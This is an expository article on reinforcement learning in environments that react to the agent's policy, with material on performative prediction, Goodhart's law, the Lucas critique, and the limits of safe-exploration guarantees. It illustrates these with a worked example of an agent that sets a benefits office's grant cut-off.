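# Environments that react to the agent experimenting on them: performative prediction, strategic behaviour and the limits of guarantees for fixed decision processes

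## Fixed environments and environments that react

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying things and recording what happens. Many of its mathematical guarantees rely on the assumption that the environment's rules stay the same while the agent learns. This assumption fits a board game better than a benefits office, where the people on whom the office tests its rules can find out about them and change their behaviour. The agent is then learning about an environment that its own trials have altered. Researchers call such environments reactive, performative or reflexive. Economists and sociologists encountered the problem decades before computer scientists did.

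For example, an office might let a learning agent allocate monthly cash grants. Households fill in a form about their income, savings and household members, and a formula uses their answers to calculate a score from 0 to 100 that rises with estimated need. Only households whose true income is below a legal limit are eligible. The office learns true incomes later, through audits, and has promised that no more than 15 per cent of grants will go to ineligible households.

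### The fixed model

The usual model for such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by five ingredients, and each has a plain counterpart in the grant office:

- A state s is what the agent has on file about a household: the latest form, the score, whether a grant is running. A household that has never applied has a state too, "not on file".
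- An action a is to pay or to refuse.
- The transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) give the chance that a household in state s, after action a, is in state s′ next month. Perhaps one refused household in twenty comes back with a higher score.
- The reward r(s,a) is a number for how good the action was. Here a grant to an eligible household earns 1. Since the form does not reveal true income, r(s, pay) is the probability that a household with such a form is eligible.
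- The discount factor γ is the weight on the next month's reward relative to this month's. With γ = 0.99, a correct grant a year from now counts for about 0.89 of one today.

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "pay every household that scores 60 or more". Its value J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent follows it.

In a fixed MDP, r and P depend only on the state and the action. The policy influences which states and actions occur, but it does not change r or P.

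A constrained MDP adds a cost function c(s,a) and a limit d, and the agent must maximise J(π) while keeping the expected discounted cost J_c(π) at or below d. The office's cap applies to the share of grants that go to ineligible households, so it has to be rewritten as a limit on a total. Each grant to an ineligible household gets a cost of 0.85, each grant to an eligible one gets a cost of −0.15, and the expected total must be zero or less. Because the constraint applies only to the expected total, the share can still exceed 15 per cent in some months. Kushwaha and colleagues treat constraints that must hold at every step as a separate, stricter kind. For a small constrained MDP with known rules, a linear program finds the best policy by searching over how often each action is taken in each state, with P, r and c as constants.

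A learning agent does not know those constants at the start. Safe exploration means learning by trial while, with high probability, never violating the constraint. The grant agent might start from a cut-off with a good audit record, say 60, and lower it only when it can infer from the data that the next cut-off would stay safely under the cap. It is not allowed to pay every applicant for six months to find out who is ineligible.

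The learning itself is usually measured by regret, the reward that the best fixed policy would have earned minus what the agent earned. If the best permitted cut-off would have given 1,130 grants a month to eligible people, and the agent gave them 920, 920 and 1,050 in its first three months, its regret is 500, ignoring discounting. This calculation assumes that the 1,130 grants a month were achievable throughout, whatever the agent tried in the meantime.

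### Three sources of change

Suppose a cut-off of 60 gives grants to 1,000 households, of which 80 (8 per cent) are ineligible. Audits of refused applicants show another 300 households scoring between 50 and 59, of which 90 are ineligible. A cut-off of 50 should then send 170 of 1,300 grants, or 13 per cent, to ineligible households. That is within the cap, so the agent lowers the cut-off, but the next audit finds that 17 per cent of grants went to ineligible households.

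The change from 8 to 13 is consistent with the fixed model. The agent has moved into states it used to refuse, but the proportion of ineligible households within each band of scores has not changed. Every policy affects the data it collects in this way.

The rise from 13 to 17 per cent differs because the bands themselves have changed. A regional wage rise may have lifted 50 of the 1,300 households over the legal line while their forms still show last year's pay, making 220 of the 1,300 ineligible. This would have happened even if the cut-off had stayed at 60. Alternatively, 60 ineligible households with scores in the 40s may have heard about the new cut-off and adjusted their answers, making 230 of 1,360 ineligible. Both come to 17 per cent, so the office cannot tell from the share alone which has happened. Fresh data would correct the agent's error if the cause was the wage rise, but recalculating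 the cut-off to exclude the adjusted forms would give households a new number to aim at.

Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied change in general, under the name of concept drift. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought a narrower problem into the field with *Performative Prediction*. They note that concept drift covers shifts from any source, whereas they assume that the deployed model determines the data. In their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) acknowledge that the formal model treats deployment as the only cause of change. In practice, several causes can act at once, as when an office sees wages rise and people adjust their forms in the same month.

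In a fixed MDP, the probabilities of what happens next depend on the current state and action, but not on the policy that chose the action. For example, an agent might give grants to households that score at or above a cut-off. It refuses a household that scores 48 whether the cut-off is 50 or 60, so the state and action are the same in both cases, and a fixed MDP requires the same probabilities for what the household does next. But the household needs only two more points to get a grant under the lower cut-off, and twelve under the higher one. If households at 48 return with a score of 50 more often when the cut-off is 50, then the transition probabilities must depend on the policy.

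A bigger model can restore the assumption of a fixed environment. If each action is the deployment of a whole policy, the environment's response is an ordinary fact about that action. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe the problem this way, as a special case of an MDP. Perdomo and colleagues grant that such a reframing is always possible, though they think it throws away the structure that makes the problem tractable. Learning by trying every action can also take too long. The grant office has 101 possible cut-offs, so if people need two months to respond to each, trying every one once takes almost seventeen years, and many of the trials would exceed the cap.

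### How people react, and the environment map

People adapt when they change their behaviour after a policy takes effect. For example, a mother turns down extra shifts once the cut-off is in force, because the added pay would lower her score. Her income really is lower than it would have been, and if it is below the legal line, her grant does not count against the cap, even though the programme led her to work fewer hours.

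People anticipate a policy when they change their behaviour because they expect it. Suppose a newspaper reports in November that the January form will ask about savings, and families spend theirs on a new roof before then. An analyst who uses December as the "before" period then measures a population that has already responded.

Gaming is changing what is measured without changing what the measure stands for. Suppose an applicant writes that her working son has moved out, though he still lives at home. The household's declared income falls but its true income doesn't, and if the true income is above the eligibility limit, the office makes one more grant to an ineligible household. Adapting and anticipating describe when people respond, so gaming can accompany either. For example, a family can prepare a false answer to a question it only expects to be asked.

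An environment can react even if no one in it is dishonest or cares about the policy. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation system recommends the fastest road out of a concert. Drivers follow the advice, the road fills up, and it is no longer the fastest.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) represents all such reactions with one notation. When an agent deploys policy π, the resulting MDP is M(π) = (S, A, P_π, r_π, ρ). The set of states S, the set of actions A, the distribution of starting states ρ and the discount factor stay fixed, while the transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π depend on the policy. The grant agent's cost function also depends on the policy, because gaming changes the chance that a household with a given form is ineligible. If "not on file" is one of the states, a rush of new applicants can be represented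 as a change in transition probabilities. The function from π to M(π) is the environment map, and a fixed MDP is the special case in which the map gives the same MDP for every policy.

The notation distinguishes how a policy performs in the environment that an earlier policy produced from how it performs in the environment that it produces itself. If adjusted forms explain the audit, the cost of the new cut-off was 13 per cent in M(cut-off 60) and is 17 per cent in M(cut-off 50). A safety proof for a fixed MDP treats these as the same number. Performative stability depends on the same distinction, since it is the condition in which a policy is best for the environment it has produced.

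The map M(π) is an idealisation. In the prediction version of the framework, Perdomo and colleagues require that deploying the same model at two different times produce the same data, which means the population has no memory. On that assumption, if the office returned to a cut-off of 60, the old 8 per cent would come back unless something outside had changed. Real applicants who have learned which answers raise a score will probably not unlearn it. M(π) also leaves out how people react to a policy that they expect but the office never deploys.

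### Older statements of the problem

The sociologist Robert Merton named one half of the problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He tells a parable about a solvent bank in 1932, where a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the rumour true. By contrast, he notes, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. His main application was to what was in effect a policy. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. The excluded workers, unemployed after the First World War, took jobs with employers whose workers were on strike, which gave the unions evidence for their claim. Merton observed that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had since admitted Black members. This is suggestive evidence that the environment, here the workers' behaviour,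 depended on the unions' rule, although the unions that admitted Black members may have differed in other ways.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower than the popular one. He required the belief to be false at the outset, and in a footnote he set aside the "suicidal prophecy", which defeats itself as the traffic forecast does. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds that the people involved must misread the causation, taking their belief to reflect a reality that it helped to create. A pupil may do well because the teacher expected it, or the teacher may have expected it because the pupil was able. The record of expectations and marks looks the same in both cases, but a different expectation would have changed the result only in the first.

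In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the stock of money, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate with the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes the remark as a throwaway line with only limited observation behind it. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 might have disturbed any such relation, but the breakdowns seemed worst in the aggregates that had become targets. Part of that could be selection, since a relation chosen for its excellent record will usually look worse afterwards even if nobody changes their behaviour. Steele's *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999) stresses that the law concerns real regularities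 that depended on the institutions of their time, not flukes.

The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on audit in British universities. Her wording omits "tend to", which left room for some measures to remain good ones. Neither version quantifies the damage or limits it to cheating by the people being measured. Goodhart noted that the authorities, too, may change their conduct or overlook manipulation to report success. A benefits office with a cap to meet, for example, has some reason to audit less strictly.

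A year after the Sydney conference the economist Robert Lucas supplied the argument that Goodhart's remark had lacked. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), attacked the practice of estimating a statistical model of the economy under one policy and using it to simulate another. The equations of such a model summarise people's decisions, people decide in the light of what they expect, and what they expect depends on the policy. He wrote the economy as

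y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), ε_t),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy variables and other outside forces, ε a random shock and λ the parameters of the policy rule. The behavioural parameters θ are a function of λ, much as the transition probabilities in M(π) are a function of π.

His best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers see the price in their own market but have to guess the general price level, and they produce more when their own price seems high by comparison. As long as average inflation stays the same, higher inflation reliably goes with higher output in the data. If a government tries to exploit this relation by raising inflation permanently, sellers come to expect the higher rate and the extra output disappears, which could not have been predicted from the original data alone.

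Lucas thought the short-term forecasts of such models were good and likely to improve, and he did not attribute all drift in their parameters to policy, since technology changes too. His argument does not establish how large the effect is in a given case, and Keynesian economists later questioned how much of the unemployment and inflation of the 1970s it explained. But Lucas rejected the hope that behaviour always shifts slowly enough to ignore. He argued that a tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary changes spending habits at once.

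Lucas also saw some hope of estimating θ(λ) from past data and forecasting people's response when a government changes a rule openly and they understand the change. When policy changes through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people learn of it gradually and partly as noise, and he expected their response to be unsystematic and impossible to forecast. An agent that explores by shifting its cut-off from month to month without telling applicants is making policy in this second way.

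## Where a safety proof for a fixed environment stops holding

An agent that changes its cut-off from month to month still has to keep the ineligible share under the cap while it learns. Researchers have proved that an agent can do this in a constrained MDP whose rules stay fixed. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives one of the stronger results, and it is easy to see which steps of its proof depend on fixed rules.

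The agent learns over K episodes of H steps each. The grant office could treat one household's year as an episode of twelve monthly decisions. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, but it knows a baseline policy π⁰ and that policy's expected cost c⁰, which is strictly below the cap d.

### Four steps to a guarantee

Before each episode, the agent pools its data from all earlier episodes. It estimates P(s′|s,a) as the fraction of times that taking action a in state s led to s′, and it averages the observed rewards and costs in the same way. Liu and colleagues call their model "non-stationary" because its probabilities may differ between January and June, but the probabilities for January are the same in every episode.

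The agent then builds a confidence set around these estimates. After N visits to a state and action, the radius is β = √(Z/N), where Z grows logarithmically with the number of states, actions and episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true reward, cost and transition probability stays within its radius of the estimate throughout learning.

To plan cautiously inside this set, the agent adds (1 + H|S|)β to each estimated cost, where |S| is the number of states. One β covers the error in the estimated cost. The remaining H|S|β covers errors in the transition probabilities, because each of the |S| probabilities can be wrong by up to β, and a household that lands in an unexpected state can add at most H to the later cost. The agent considers only policies whose inflated cost is at most d. It picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, which encourages it to try actions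 it knows little about.

Early on, the estimates are so rough that even safe policies look dangerous, so the agent uses only π⁰ until the inflated cost of π⁰ drops below the midpoint between c⁰ and d.

For every other policy that the agent may deploy, the proof establishes that

true cost ≤ inflated cost ≤ d.

With probability at least 1 − δ, no deployed policy has an expected cost above the cap. Regret grows roughly with √K, so the average loss per episode tends to zero.

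The guarantee is extremely conservative. Suppose the state is the score, from 0 to 100, or "not on file", and the office follows 100,000 households for a year each with δ = 0.05. After 10,000 visits to a given state and action in a given month, the agent still adds about 67 to a cost that cannot exceed 1, so in practice it would never leave π⁰. An office that wanted to learn anything would need much tighter intervals but would rely on the same four steps.

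The proof relies on a fixed P in two places. To show that the confidence set holds, Liu and colleagues imagine K independent draws of the next state for every state, action and month, all from the same P, and treat the agent's nth visit as revealing the nth draw. The draws are like a stack of cards filled in before learning began. The agent's policy determines which cards it turns over, but not what is written on them. The proof relies on P again when it compares the true cost with the inflated cost, because the true cost is the cost under the same P that generated the data.

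### The same steps when the environment reacts

When the environment is M(π), the cards are no longer written in advance, because what they say depends on the policy in force.

Pooling then mixes samples from different environments. Suppose the agent has 1,000 observations of refused households with a score of 48 under a cut-off of 60, and 5 per cent of them return with a score of 50. It has another 1,000 observations of such households under a cut-off of 50, and 15 per cent of those return with a score of 50. The pooled estimate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 8.7 to 11.3. Neither true rate lies inside this interval, and more data in the same proportions would only narrow it around 10 per cent.

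There may be no policy that produces the average. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, constructs an environment in which one action's success rate is, say, 60 per cent if the policy chooses it less than half the time and 40 per cent otherwise. An agent with equal amounts of data from both cases would centre its confidence set on 50 per cent, which is wrong for every policy it could deploy.

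The agent could avoid this by using only the data from its current policy. The confidence set would then be valid for the current environment, but the agent would still be evaluating its next plan in the wrong one. Write J_c(π, M) for the expected cost of policy π in MDP M. The data can support

J_c(π_new, M(π_old)) ≤ d,

whereas the cap requires

J_c(π_new, M(π_new)) ≤ d.

The same gap appears in *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026), which studies constraints whose probabilities depend on the decision. The method draws samples under the current decision and picks the best new decision that satisfies the constraint on every sample. For example, an office could sample 90 ineligible applicants and set the new cut-off just above their highest score. By the paper's theorem, the office could then be 99 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of ineligible applicants would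 pass. But the 5 per cent refers to applicants who face the old cut-off. Zhu and Han repeat the procedure until the decision stops changing. Once it does, the decision satisfies the constraint in the environment it produces, but each earlier decision is certified only for the environment produced by the decision before it.

Returning to the baseline π⁰ may not restore its old cost, since applicants may remember what they learned under other policies. To be dependable, a baseline would have to be safe in every environment the agent's experiments could produce. Zhu and Han make a similar assumption in their convergence proof, which requires a single decision that satisfies the constraint with some margin in every environment that any decision can produce.

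Paying nobody doesn't qualify as such a baseline. Its cost is zero in any environment, which is exactly the office's rewritten cap, and Liu and colleagues need c⁰ to be strictly below the cap. Paying only households whose income an inspector has checked against tax records might qualify, if the inspectors are accurate and the office can afford them.

### A pilot of 10,000 grants

Suppose the cap is 10 per cent instead of 15, and the office tries a new scoring rule in a pilot. It makes 10,000 grants and refuses 8,000 ineligible applicants. Audits find that 800 of the grants, or 8 per cent, went to ineligible people. The standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000), or 0.27 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval is about 8 ± 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, which Liu and colleagues use, is more conservative and gives ± 1.4 points. Both intervals lie below the cap, so the office adopts the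 rule everywhere.

During the pilot, most of the country was still under the old rule, and few applicants had heard of the new one. After the rollout, applicants hear which answers raise a score. In a group the size of the pilot's, a tenth of the 8,000 ineligible applicants whom the office would have refused learn to pass. The office now makes 10,800 grants, of which 1,600 (14.8 per cent) go to ineligible people.

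The pilot correctly estimated the new rule's effect among people who had not yet responded to it. With a million grants, the interval would have been about ± 0.05 points, still centred on about 8 per cent. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but sampling error did not cause the breach. The office needed to know how many refused applicants would learn to pass. The cap is breached once 223 of the 8,000 do so, which is under 3 per cent, and the pilot collected no data on this. Finding out how often real trials mislead in this way would require data from those trials.

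Returning to the old rule may not help either. Suppose it was stricter and gave this group 6,000 grants, of which 300 (5 per cent) went to ineligible people. If half of the 800 who learned to pass the new rule can also pass the old one, returning to it produces 700 ineligible grants out of 6,400, or 10.9 per cent, so a baseline that was well within the cap now exceeds it.

### How far a value can move

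If policies can shift the transition probabilities only slightly, a calculation that assumes a fixed environment should be roughly right. The error depends on the size of the shift and on how far ahead the agent looks.

Mandal measures the shift by the transition range ε_P, the largest distance between a reference set of transition probabilities and those that any policy induces. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, so moving a probability of 0.01 from one next state to another adds 0.01 for each state, or 0.02 in total.

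Suppose the agent follows the same policy under two sets of transition probabilities, P and P̄, that differ by at most ε_P in every state and for every action. Let x(s,a) be the discounted share of time the agent spends taking action a in state s under P, and x̄(s,a) the same share under P̄. Each set of shares adds up to 1. Let D be the sum of |x(s,a) − x̄(s,a)| over all states and actions.

A state gets its share of time partly from the starting distribution, which is the same in both cases, and partly from the states before it, with weight γ. The inflow can differ because the earlier shares already differ, which contributes at most γD, or because the transition probabilities differ, which contributes at most γε_P. Hence

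D ≤ γD + γε_P, and so D ≤ γε_P/(1 − γ).

Since both sets of shares add up to 1, whatever some states gain others must lose, and only D/2 of the time actually moves. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst that can happen is that all of it moves from a reward of 1 to a reward of 0. The value is the average reward under these shares, divided by 1 − γ. So the value changes by at most

γε_P / (2(1 − γ)²).

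For γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.02 this is 0.9, on a scale that runs from 0 to 10.

A small example shows that the factor of one half could not be much smaller. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays forever in a state with reward 1 has a value of 10. If it instead has a 1 per cent chance at each step of moving to a state where the reward is always 0, the value falls to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or 9.17. The loss of 0.83 is close to the bound.

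An office that changes its rule should double the figure to 1.8, because the range is a distance from a reference and two induced environments can lie on opposite sides of it, 2ε_P apart. The planning horizon matters even more. With a monthly γ of 0.99, which a grant office might use, the original bound is 99 on a scale of 100, and the leak in the example actually destroys about half the value.

The derivation uses only the spread of the rewards, so it also applies to the office's costs, which range from −0.1 for an eligible grant to 0.9 for an ineligible one under the 10 per cent cap. It does not cover gaming that changes the chance that a household with a given form is ineligible. If such gaming changes the expected cost of each decision by up to η, the bound grows by η/(1 − γ).

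The bound also shows what a standard forecasting tool leaves out. The performance difference lemma, which Mandal takes from a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford, compares two policies in the same MDP:

J(π′, M) − J(π, M) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s x′(s) Σ_a [π′(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q(s,a).

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the old policy π afterwards, and x′(s) is the share of time that the new policy π′ spends in state s. The lemma adds up the advantage of the new choices over the states that the new policy will visit. It lets an agent estimate the gain from a change before making it. When the environment reacts, the actual gain has a second part:

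J(π′, M(π′)) − J(π, M(π)) = [J(π′, M(π)) − J(π, M(π))] + [J(π′, M(π′)) − J(π′, M(π))].

The lemma gives the first bracket, and the value-shift bound limits the second. When the office lowered its cut-off from 60 to 50 and applicants adjusted their forms, the ineligible share rose from 8 to 17 per cent. The first bracket corresponds to the rise from 8 to 13 per cent, and the second to the rise from 13 to 17. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.02, a forecast gain of less than 1.8 could be a loss. Mandal also proves a lower bound for agents with limited data, so better algorithms cannot remove the problem entirely.

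### Putting beliefs into the state

One reply is that the rules were fixed all along and the state was incomplete. If the state also includes b, what applicants believe about the scoring rule, then the probabilities P(s′,b′|s,b,a) could stay the same whatever the agent does. This is correct in principle, and the guarantee for a fixed MDP would apply again if the agent could observe b and start afresh in each episode.

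The form does not record what a household believes, so the office would have to survey applicants or track what shapes their beliefs, such as earlier cut-offs, press reports, advice leaflets and how many neighbours have received grants. It would also have to treat the choice of cut-off as an action, because people respond to the rule as well as to the decision in their own case. If the agent cannot see b, it counts households with different beliefs together and makes the pooling error again.

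Adding beliefs also slows learning. Ten levels of belief multiply the number of states by ten. In Liu and colleagues' bounds, the leading term of the regret then grows about 32-fold, and the number of episodes in which the agent may have to use the baseline grows a thousandfold.

The resets are harder to replace than the observations. Every episode in the theorem begins from the same known distribution of states. A new applicant has a new file, but if her neighbours have been applying for a year, their experience has already shaped her beliefs. Once beliefs are part of the state, the agent has one long history instead of K repetitions. Some states, such as the public never having heard of the scoring rule, occur only once, so the agent cannot return to them to try a different policy or average over repeated visits. Mandal's algorithms likewise need fresh samples from the new environment after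 each deployment, and the paper leaves open what happens when reactions are gradual or depend on history.

### Adding a safety margin

The office could also aim below the cap. If it knows ε_P, it can require

J_c(π, P̄) ≤ d − γε_P / (2(1 − γ)²),

where P̄ is the reference set of transition probabilities. Leaving aside sampling error and changes in the costs themselves, the policy then stays under the cap in whatever environment it produces. People's reactions need not be smooth or gradual, as long as they stay within the range.

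Suppose the office had known during the pilot that at most a tenth of the refused ineligible applicants would learn to pass. With 10,000 grants and 8,000 refused ineligible applicants, that would mean up to 800 more grants to ineligible people. The office could then accept a rule only if it gave no more than 280 grants to ineligible people in the pilot, because 1,080 out of 10,800 is exactly 10 per cent. It would have rejected the rule that scored 8 per cent. But the office would need another source for the one-tenth bound, because a pilot in which nobody reacts cannot show how many people will learn to pass. If 15 per cent do, even the rule that scored 2.8 per cent in the pilot ends up at 13.2 per cent.

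Zhu and Han instead assume that the probability of satisfying the constraint changes by at most a fixed amount for each unit of change in the deployed decision. An office could then proceed in small steps. If the old data predict an ineligible share of 9 per cent for a cut-off two points lower, and the reaction adds at most 0.4 percentage points for each point of the cut-off, the actual share will be at most 9.8 per cent. For their procedure to converge, the reaction must also be weak enough that a change in the current decision leads to a smaller change in the next one. Zhu and Han call their method model-free because the algorithm needs only samples, but the guarantee depends on these limits on how people react, which the algorithm does not check.

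### Treating the reaction as drift

Some learning algorithms expect the environment to change and give more weight to recent data. Their guarantees usually depend on a drift budget, which is the total change in the transition probabilities over the learning period:

B = Σ_t ‖P_{t+1} − P_t‖.

If B grows more slowly than the number of rounds, such an algorithm can often still bring its average loss towards zero. When the drift comes from wages or the weather, outside conditions determine B, and a designer can try to estimate it in advance.

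In a reactive environment P_t is P_{π_t}, so the agent's own updates add to the budget B. Suppose an agent alternates every month between cut-offs of 50 and 60. At a score of 48 the two environments are 0.2 apart, since the chance of returning with a score of 50 moves from 5 to 15 per cent. Each month therefore adds 0.2 to B, or 2.4 a year, so B grows in proportion to time and the guarantee becomes empty. An agent that makes smaller and smaller updates causes less drift, but it also explores less, so a proof would have to control both drift and exploration.

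Another limitation of recent data for safety is that they come from the policy before the update, whereas the cap applies from the first day of the new one. Mandal also cites earlier results showing that learning is computationally hard in general when transition probabilities change, and that the data may not contain enough information when the agent sees only the outcomes of its own actions.

### Limiting the speed of adjustment

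*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes including the agent's speed of adaptation in the definition of safety. Its method estimates current conditions from recent transitions and forecasts how far they will shift over a short horizon. It compares that distance with a threshold based on the shifts after which the agent recovered acceptably safe behaviour in training runs. If the forecast exceeds the threshold, a filter allows only actions with a lower predicted risk, and the agent also receives a penalty for risky actions while it learns. The method does not cap how fast the agent changes its policy.

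Little of this is proved. The paper gives proof sketches for three claims:

- The probability of a violation rises at most in proportion to the change in conditions, if the transition probabilities and costs themselves vary smoothly with those conditions. This is a relative of the value-shift bound, and it presupposes the limit on sensitivity that an office would need to find out.
- A forecast shift below the threshold lies within the range from which the agent has recovered before. This is true by construction, because that is how the method sets the threshold.
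- Replacing a rejected action with the admissible action of lowest predicted risk does not raise the predicted risk of the next step. The claim depends on the quality of the risk estimates, and Tomashevskiy says that it is not an unconditional guarantee of safety.

The experiments use one driving simulator with ten random seeds. In the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic conditions, the full method reduced the share of unsafe steps from 6.9 to 4.4 per cent. The filter alone reached 5.1 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals, and later did better than the full method (3.1 against 4.0 per cent). These figures are weak evidence about recovery from a change, because conditions switched on about half of all steps. Each window therefore contained roughly 500 further switches, and the unprotected agent was no safer long after a switch (7.0 per cent) than soon after it. Tomashevskiy does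 not fully report how well the agents performed the driving task, so it is unclear how much the extra safety reduced performance.

The more basic difficulty for a reactive environment is that the traffic conditions switched at random, regardless of what the agent did. But in the grant office, tightening the rule is itself a policy change that applicants would respond to.

Limiting how fast the cut-off moves, for example to one point a quarter, would give the office time to audit the response to each step before taking the next. If the office also knew an upper bound on how strongly people react, the limit could keep every step under the cap, by the same arithmetic as the margin. Without that bound, even a one-point step could set off a large response. Applicants who notice which way the cut-off is moving may also prepare for the one they expect next year, and the audit of a small step would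 then measure a reaction to a much larger one.

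## Mathematical results on retraining a model that changes its own data

An office that finds its data out of date can collect new data, refit its rule and repeat. This process settles only if some rule fits the data it produces. Economists debated a simpler version of this problem long before machine learning. They asked whether a public forecast can be right if people react to it.

### The fixed-point argument

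Suppose the grant office announces each January what share of eligible households will apply that year. A high forecast makes people expect long queues, so fewer apply. If the office forecasts p, the share that applies is g(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. If it forecasts 80 per cent, 40 per cent apply, and if it forecasts 40 per cent, 60 per cent apply. A forecast of 53.3 per cent is accurate, because 53.3 per cent then apply. This counts against a 1928 thesis in which the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued from self-defeating forecasts like the first two that accurate economic forecasting is generally impossible.

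In 1954, Herbert Simon proved that such a forecast exists under broad conditions, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. For a single forecast, g(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, because a share cannot be below 0 or above 1. If g has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. For several forecasts at once, a fixed-point theorem from topology proves the same result.

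The proof doesn't give a method for finding the forecast, and it fails if the reaction has jumps. Jumps are common where somebody acts on a cut-off. If a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60 per cent, a tiny change in the prediction can change whether a pupil gets that help.

Perdomo gives an example in which an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is right. But a forecaster could toss a coin each time to choose between 0.5 and 0.502. The event then happens 51 per cent of the time after a forecast of 0.5 and 49.2 per cent of the time after a forecast of 0.502, which averages 50.1 per cent, the same as the average forecast.

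Perdomo proves that randomised forecasts can always be right on average in this way, both overall and within a chosen list of groups, and that algorithms can find them efficiently. The outcome can depend on the forecast in any way, as long as the forecast doesn't change the facts it is based on. One such algorithm keeps a tally of its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases, and picks the forecast at which the tally is zero. If the tally is positive for every possible forecast, past forecasts have been too low and the algorithm predicts 1. If it is always negative, the algorithm predicts 0. Since each new forecast offsets the accumulated error, the total error after n forecasts grows only like √n, and the average error shrinks like 1/√n.

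### Performative risk, stability and optimality

Machine-learning researchers ask the same question about whole models. Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. This distribution map is the counterpart, for prediction, of the environment map M(π). If ℓ(z;θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is

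PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z;θ),

the expected loss on the data that the model itself produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model θ_S satisfies a different condition:

E_{z∼D(θ_S)} ℓ(z;θ_S) ≤ E_{z∼D(θ_S)} ℓ(z;θ) for every θ.

Here the data stay fixed at D(θ_S), so the condition compares θ_S with its rivals on data that the rivals did not produce.

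Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can apply to the grant office. Let X be +1 for a household that has recently lost a job and −1 for one that hasn't, and let Y be 1 if the household still needs a grant in a year's time. The model predicts that Y = 1 with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ measures how strongly need would depend on recent job loss without any predictions, and ε measures how much the predictions add to that dependence. They might add to it because caseworkers give less job-hunting help to households they expect to stay on grants.

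With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model fitted to data from before any deployment has θ = μ = 0.20. A stable model must match the data it produces, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal model minimises the expected squared error, ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.33.

| Model | θ | Predicted need after a job loss | Actual need | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
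| Ignores its own effect | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though its predictions are too extreme, because extreme predictions push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. In the story, the office gains accuracy by leaving more households dependent on grants after a job loss. "Optimal" therefore means only that the model does best by the chosen loss. Perdomo notes that a designer can choose a loss that rewards good outcomes instead of accurate predictions.

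Stability is easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an analyst can confirm that a model is stable using only the data from its own deployment. To confirm that it is optimal, the analyst would have to know how each alternative model would perform on the data that alternative would produce.

### When retraining settles

In the coin example, each round of retraining fits the model to the data that the last one produced:

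θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t.

If the office starts from θ = 0, a model that predicts 50 per cent for everyone, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. Each retraining cuts the distance to the stable value of 0.25 to a fifth of its previous size. If the office started with the optimal model, θ = 0.333, retraining would move it to 0.267, then to 0.253 and on towards 0.25, and its error would rise.

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation and prove that it converges under three conditions:

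- The sensitivity is ε, meaning that a change of one unit in the model moves the data distribution by at most ε. They measure this by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one has to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is smooth with constant β. Its slope with respect to θ, which tells the fitting procedure which way to adjust, changes by at most β per unit change in the data or the model.
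- The loss is strongly convex with constant α. It is bowl-shaped, and its slope changes by at least α for each unit that the model moves.

If ε is less than α/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

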